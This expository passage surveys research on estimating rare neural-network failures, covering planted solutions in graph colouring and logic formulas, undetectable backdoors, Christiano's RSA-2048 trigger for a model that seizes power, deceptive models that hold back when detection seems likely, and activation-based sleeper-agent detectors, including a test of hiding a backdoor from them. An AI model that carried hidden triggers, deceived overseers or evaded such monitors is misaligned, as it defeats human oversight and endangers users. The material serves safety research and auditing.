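Wind, heat and corrosion act on a structure regardless of which weaknesses its engineer has overlooked. Suppose a steel frame has 1,000 joints, one of which has a defect that no inspection would reveal. Corrosion that weakens one joint at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of weakening the defective one, but a saboteur who has studied the frame will choose that joint.

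Risk analysts disagree about whether to give a deliberate attack a fixed probability. Some do, because an owner with a limited budget has to compare attacks with storms and fires, and even a rough number makes the comparison explicit. Others object that attackers respond to defences. If the owner reinforces the defective joint, the saboteur chooses another, so the probability depends on the owner's decision about what to reinforce, which it was supposed to inform.

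Neural network failures fall somewhere between corrosion and sabotage. Developers test a model and train away the failures they find, so those that remain are disproportionately ones the tests miss. Someone could also hide a failure on purpose, and a capable model could avoid misbehaving when detection seemed likely.

### A state that nothing nearby points to

Physicists can construct systems whose lowest-energy state is practically impossible to find. Krzakala and Zdeborová did this with graph colouring in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009). A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by links. The task is to give each point one of q colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The energy of a colouring is the number of links that break this rule, so a proper colouring has zero energy.

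Researchers plant a solution by colouring the points at random and then adding random links only between points of different colours. This guarantees that the original colouring is proper, but anyone who receives the graph without the colours has to find it.

Suppose there are 1,000 points, five colours and 7,500 links, so that each point has 15 links on average. In an ordinary random graph, a given colouring is proper with probability about (4/5)⁷⁵⁰⁰. There are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ colourings, so the expected number of proper ones is about 10⁻²⁸, and the ordinary graph almost certainly has none, while the planted graph has at least one.

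It is very hard to tell the two graphs apart without finding the planted colouring. Using methods from the physics of glasses, Krzakala and Zdeborová conclude that the graphs have the same properties, apart from the planted colouring, as long as the average number of links per point is below (q − 1)² for q colours, or 16 for five colours. They tried the best available algorithms on planted graphs that were below this limit but had too many links for an ordinary graph to be colourable. None found a solution in a reasonable time. Above the limit, the extra links make the planted colouring easier to find. With 20 links per point, a simulation that cooled the system slowly enough found it.

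A tail estimate could be badly wrong in the example with 15 links per point. At low temperatures the planted state has nearly all the probability, but a simulation that starts elsewhere will practically never reach it, so the researcher would report a probability near 0 when the true value is near 1.

Krzakala and Zdeborová compare the planted state to a crystal that a cooled liquid fails to form. Real liquids usually freeze, because a small crystal can form in one place and grow. In the earlier freezing example, the crystal needed only 125 molecules to cross the barrier, regardless of the amount of liquid. A random graph has no region where a solution could start to grow, and the barrier rises in proportion to the number of points.

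The number of links that break the rule, which is the obvious progress measure, can fall a long way in colourings unrelated to the planted one and then stop falling. The number of points that match the planted colouring would work much better, as would the committor, but nobody can calculate either without already knowing the answer. Any progress measure that was quick to compute and worked well would turn splitting into a fast algorithm for finding the planted colouring. Nobody has proved that such a measure is impossible, but the best known algorithms fail on these graphs, so a better progress measure is unlikely to be enough.

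### A trigger made from a logical formula

The Alignment Research Center uses another kind of puzzle to show how selection can make an estimate for a network misleading. In this puzzle, a model misbehaves only when its input satisfies a particular logical formula. The input sets each variable to true or false, and the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". The input satisfies the formula if every clause holds.

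A clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, the probability of satisfying 155 of them is (7/8)¹⁵⁵, or about 10⁻⁹.

This is exactly right on average over random formulas. In a random formula, a separate coin toss decides whether each variable in each clause has to be true or false. Any fixed input therefore satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, independently of the others, and satisfies the whole formula with probability (7/8)¹⁵⁵. Since this holds for every input, the average fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula is also (7/8)¹⁵⁵.

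The estimate can be badly wrong for a formula that someone selected. Each formula below has 155 clauses and 100 variables:

| How someone chose the clauses | Chance that a random input satisfies them all |
|---|---|
| At random (average over formulas) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| At random, except that 20 clauses ask for x₁ to be true and none ask for it to be false | about 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Random variables, but every clause asks only for true values | about 10⁻⁵ |
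| Every clause includes "x₁ is true" | at least ½ |

ARC describes refinements that detect some of these patterns. For example, one can calculate the probability separately for each possible number of true variables and then combine the results, which accounts for the third row. But each refinement corrects only the kind of bias it was designed to detect.

A solution can also be planted in a formula. A random formula with 600 clauses and 100 variables has on average only 0.00002 satisfying inputs, but picking an input first and keeping only clauses that it satisfies guarantees at least one. With this method, 4/7 of the conditions in the clauses match the hidden input rather than half, so counting how often each variable appears with and without negation gives a better-than-chance guess at its value. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) describes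 "quiet" plantings that remove this bias. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) extends the idea to several solutions and proves limits on how well a broad class of statistical algorithms can detect them.

### Why no estimator can be accurate on every network

Deciding whether such a formula has any satisfying input is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for many other problems that seem intractable. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

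An accurate estimator would be such a method. If its relative error is limited, it must return zero when the formula has no satisfying input, because the true probability is zero, and a positive number when the formula has at least one. This holds even if the estimate can be wrong by a factor of a million, since a million times zero is still zero. ARC therefore acknowledges that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general. Plain sampling doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees only a small absolute error and can't distinguish a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero.

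The hardness result is about the worst case. It would apply equally to structural engineering, because one could write down a limit state function that is negative only when the loads satisfy a hard formula. Engineers can ignore this because nobody designs bridges like that. The result alone doesn't show that trained networks are hard to analyse, but it does mean that a reliable method has to use something particular about them.

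Suppose a function has N possible inputs, and it is equally likely to be harmless on all of them or harmful on exactly one, with no practical way to tell which case holds. ARC's fallback is a best guess, and it considers 1/(2N) a reasonable one. The true probability is either 0 or 1/N, so this estimate is wrong for every individual function but right on average.

### A trigger that no test would contain

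Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, proposed an example in which even a correct probability would be misleading. A model behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, then tries to seize power. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the factors, but checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication.

Each factor is about 1,024 bits long, so a random string of that length has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of them. Any test distribution anyone could write down today would give the trigger a similarly negligible probability. But computers may one day be powerful enough to factor the number, and the news would then reach the model, so the trigger could be quite likely to occur during the model's lifetime.

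Importance sampling wouldn't help, because building a proposal distribution that produces the trigger would mean factoring RSA-2048. Training the model to reduce the estimated probability wouldn't help much either, since a contribution of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would be too small to detect among larger errors. Someone who understood the weights well enough might notice that the model multiplies numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. They would then know the condition for misbehaviour, though not an input that meets it, and that would be far more useful than knowing the probability.

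### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody else can detect with a practical amount of computation. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

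One theorem applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the people inspecting the model can run it and cannot read its weights. If secure digital signatures exist, these people cannot find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Other theorems hold even when inspectors have all the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network with a single layer of random features. These theorems assume either that certain lattice problems are hard to solve or that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually linked points hidden in a random graph.

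*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended results of this kind to deep networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, with some restrictions on the later layers. Networks with and without the backdoor are so similar statistically that no test of the weights could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computation. The backdoor is weaker, however, because the trainer can turn any input into a different one with almost the same output, but can't choose that output.

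Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient algorithm can find them. The dishonest trainer knows some of these pairs. A colouring planted in a graph can be hidden in the same way if the graph has few enough links to allow many other colourings.

These theorems are a bigger problem for certifying a model than for estimating how often it fails. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare in normal use. An estimate close to zero would therefore be correct for ordinary users but would offer no protection against someone with the key.

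### What a record of training can reveal

ARC proposes to address the problem of selected weights by building the explanation alongside training, with a complete record of the data, the random numbers and every change to the weights. An algorithm would start by treating the network as random and update its estimate as training added structure. If this took as long as training, it would double the computation required, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

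The method is much more developed for random systems than for trained ones. ARC reports a mechanistic algorithm that is competitive with sampling at estimating how often a random input satisfies a random logical formula. The same approach works for a related geometric problem with random directions, but ARC has no solution when a learning algorithm chooses the directions.

The explanation may also have to include claims that nobody can check from the weights. Suppose training tries a million random networks and keeps the one that happens to misbehave most often. There may be no structure in the weights that explains why this network is unusually bad. An algorithm with access to the search could report that it is, but the estimator would have to use that report without verifying it.

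A more serious objection is that a record can contain information that nobody can extract. In Goldwasser and colleagues' strongest results, a dishonest trainer runs the standard algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even someone who sees those numbers cannot distinguish them from random ones. The researchers suggest the customer could supply the random numbers or demand proof that the trainer generated them honestly. A developer who controls the whole training process has less reason to worry about this attack.

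Hiding a trigger is harder for an attacker who can only influence the training labels. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on labelled examples installs the rule, the defender can learn the rule by running the same kind of training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

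Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a harder rule, which used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

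In these tests the defender received labelled triggers, but finding the triggers is the main difficulty with a rare failure. Kaneko therefore also tried an existing search method that proposes triggers using only the model. The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger was one phrase, or two that had to appear together, but when ten phrases had to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

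An attacker who can write any function directly into the model has more options. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that defence is impossible for types of function rich enough to support obfuscation (disguising a program so that its code reveals no more than its behaviour does).

### When a rough estimate is enough

ARC hopes that a rough estimate could expose deliberate misbehaviour, but this depends on catastrophic actions being much more likely from a deceptive model than from a harmless one. Such actions are complicated, so a harmless model would almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive model would sometimes choose one, perhaps because it mistook a test for a real opportunity.

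For example, suppose a harmless model would produce a catastrophic plan once in 10³⁰ uses and a deceptive one once in 10¹². Sampling could not distinguish them, but estimates of these probabilities could, even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of a million.

A deceptive model might also misbehave at random with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per use. It would have only a 1% chance of misbehaving in ten million training episodes, but would misbehave about ten times in ten billion uses. A rough estimate of this probability from the weights could reveal the danger before deployment.

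The argument depends on deceptive models being more likely than harmless ones to misbehave under the test distribution. But the model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 has only about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ probability of doing so, far lower than the harmless model's 10⁻³⁰, so ranking the two by estimated risk would put them in the wrong order. ARC accepts that its current proposals would miss some deceptive models of this kind.

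Errors can also be much larger than a factor of a million, as in the earlier example of 20 features that might switch on together. And the argument does not cover accidental failures.

### A structured part and a random part

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected to make the network perform well, and a part that is effectively random. An estimator could then track the structure in detail and use cumulants for the random part, as it does for an untrained network.

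This could greatly reduce how much anyone has to understand, because the random part would need only a statistical summary. Physicists do something similar when they treat a few slow variables explicitly and represent everything else as heat. But the researchers have not yet worked out how to make the split, and they expect to need the record of training to find the relevant structure.

A remainder that passes statistical tests for randomness may still be harmful. The planted graph passes them, and so does the altered first layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction. An estimator that treated that layer as random would get typical outputs right but miss what the trainer had hidden. Nobody has shown that ordinary training hides failures this well without an attacker, but it could still leave structure that a particular test fails to detect and that affects a probability of 10⁻⁹.

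### Signs of a hidden trigger in the activations

Experiments on trained models give some evidence of how well their triggers are hidden. In the best-known design, researchers train a language model to behave normally unless its prompt contains a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues detected one such "sleeper agent", which behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when the year was 2024.

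Researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. The difference between the average activations defined a direction, and they scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. This method did not require examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes of this kind ranked prompts that would cause misbehaviour above ordinary ones in more than 99% of comparisons.

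However, the probe recognises the trigger only once it is in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and found features in the activations that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. A monitor could use such signals to stop a model just before it misbehaves, but an auditor can't use them to decide which prompts to try.

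*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for signs of hidden behaviour that appear without the trigger. The researchers took a public model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts contain no triggers, the clean model should learn to match everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then compared the two models on 518 groups of ten new prompts.

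One of the suspect models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the quotes, but the difference in activations on them was 6.1 standard deviations above average, the largest of all 518 groups. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional series were 2.7 standard deviations above average. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could have found it by following these leads.

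Across eight models with backdoors, prompts similar to the trigger scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and in two of the models the gap was less than 1. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the search easier. They tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising unusual activations while training the suspect model. With a mild penalty, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggers instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. They take this as evidence that hiding the signal damages the backdoor. But a backdoor that works half the time could be almost as dangerous as one that always works, and an auditor who checked only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

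Another method exploits models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that gets a model to reproduce such examples and searches them for possible triggers. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

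*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the scanner on other models. The scanner ranked the true trigger first on a publicly released model with a backdoor. It found no trigger in 18 models whose bad behaviour was set off by a type of task rather than a particular phrase, though it did get them to show that behaviour.

None of these studies estimates how often a hidden behaviour would occur, but their results could help with the sampling. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses. If prompts near a trigger have unusual activations or sometimes cause the behaviour, splitting can use these signs to track progress, and importance sampling can concentrate on that region. An arbitrary password may have no nearby prompts with these signs, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect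 their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts.
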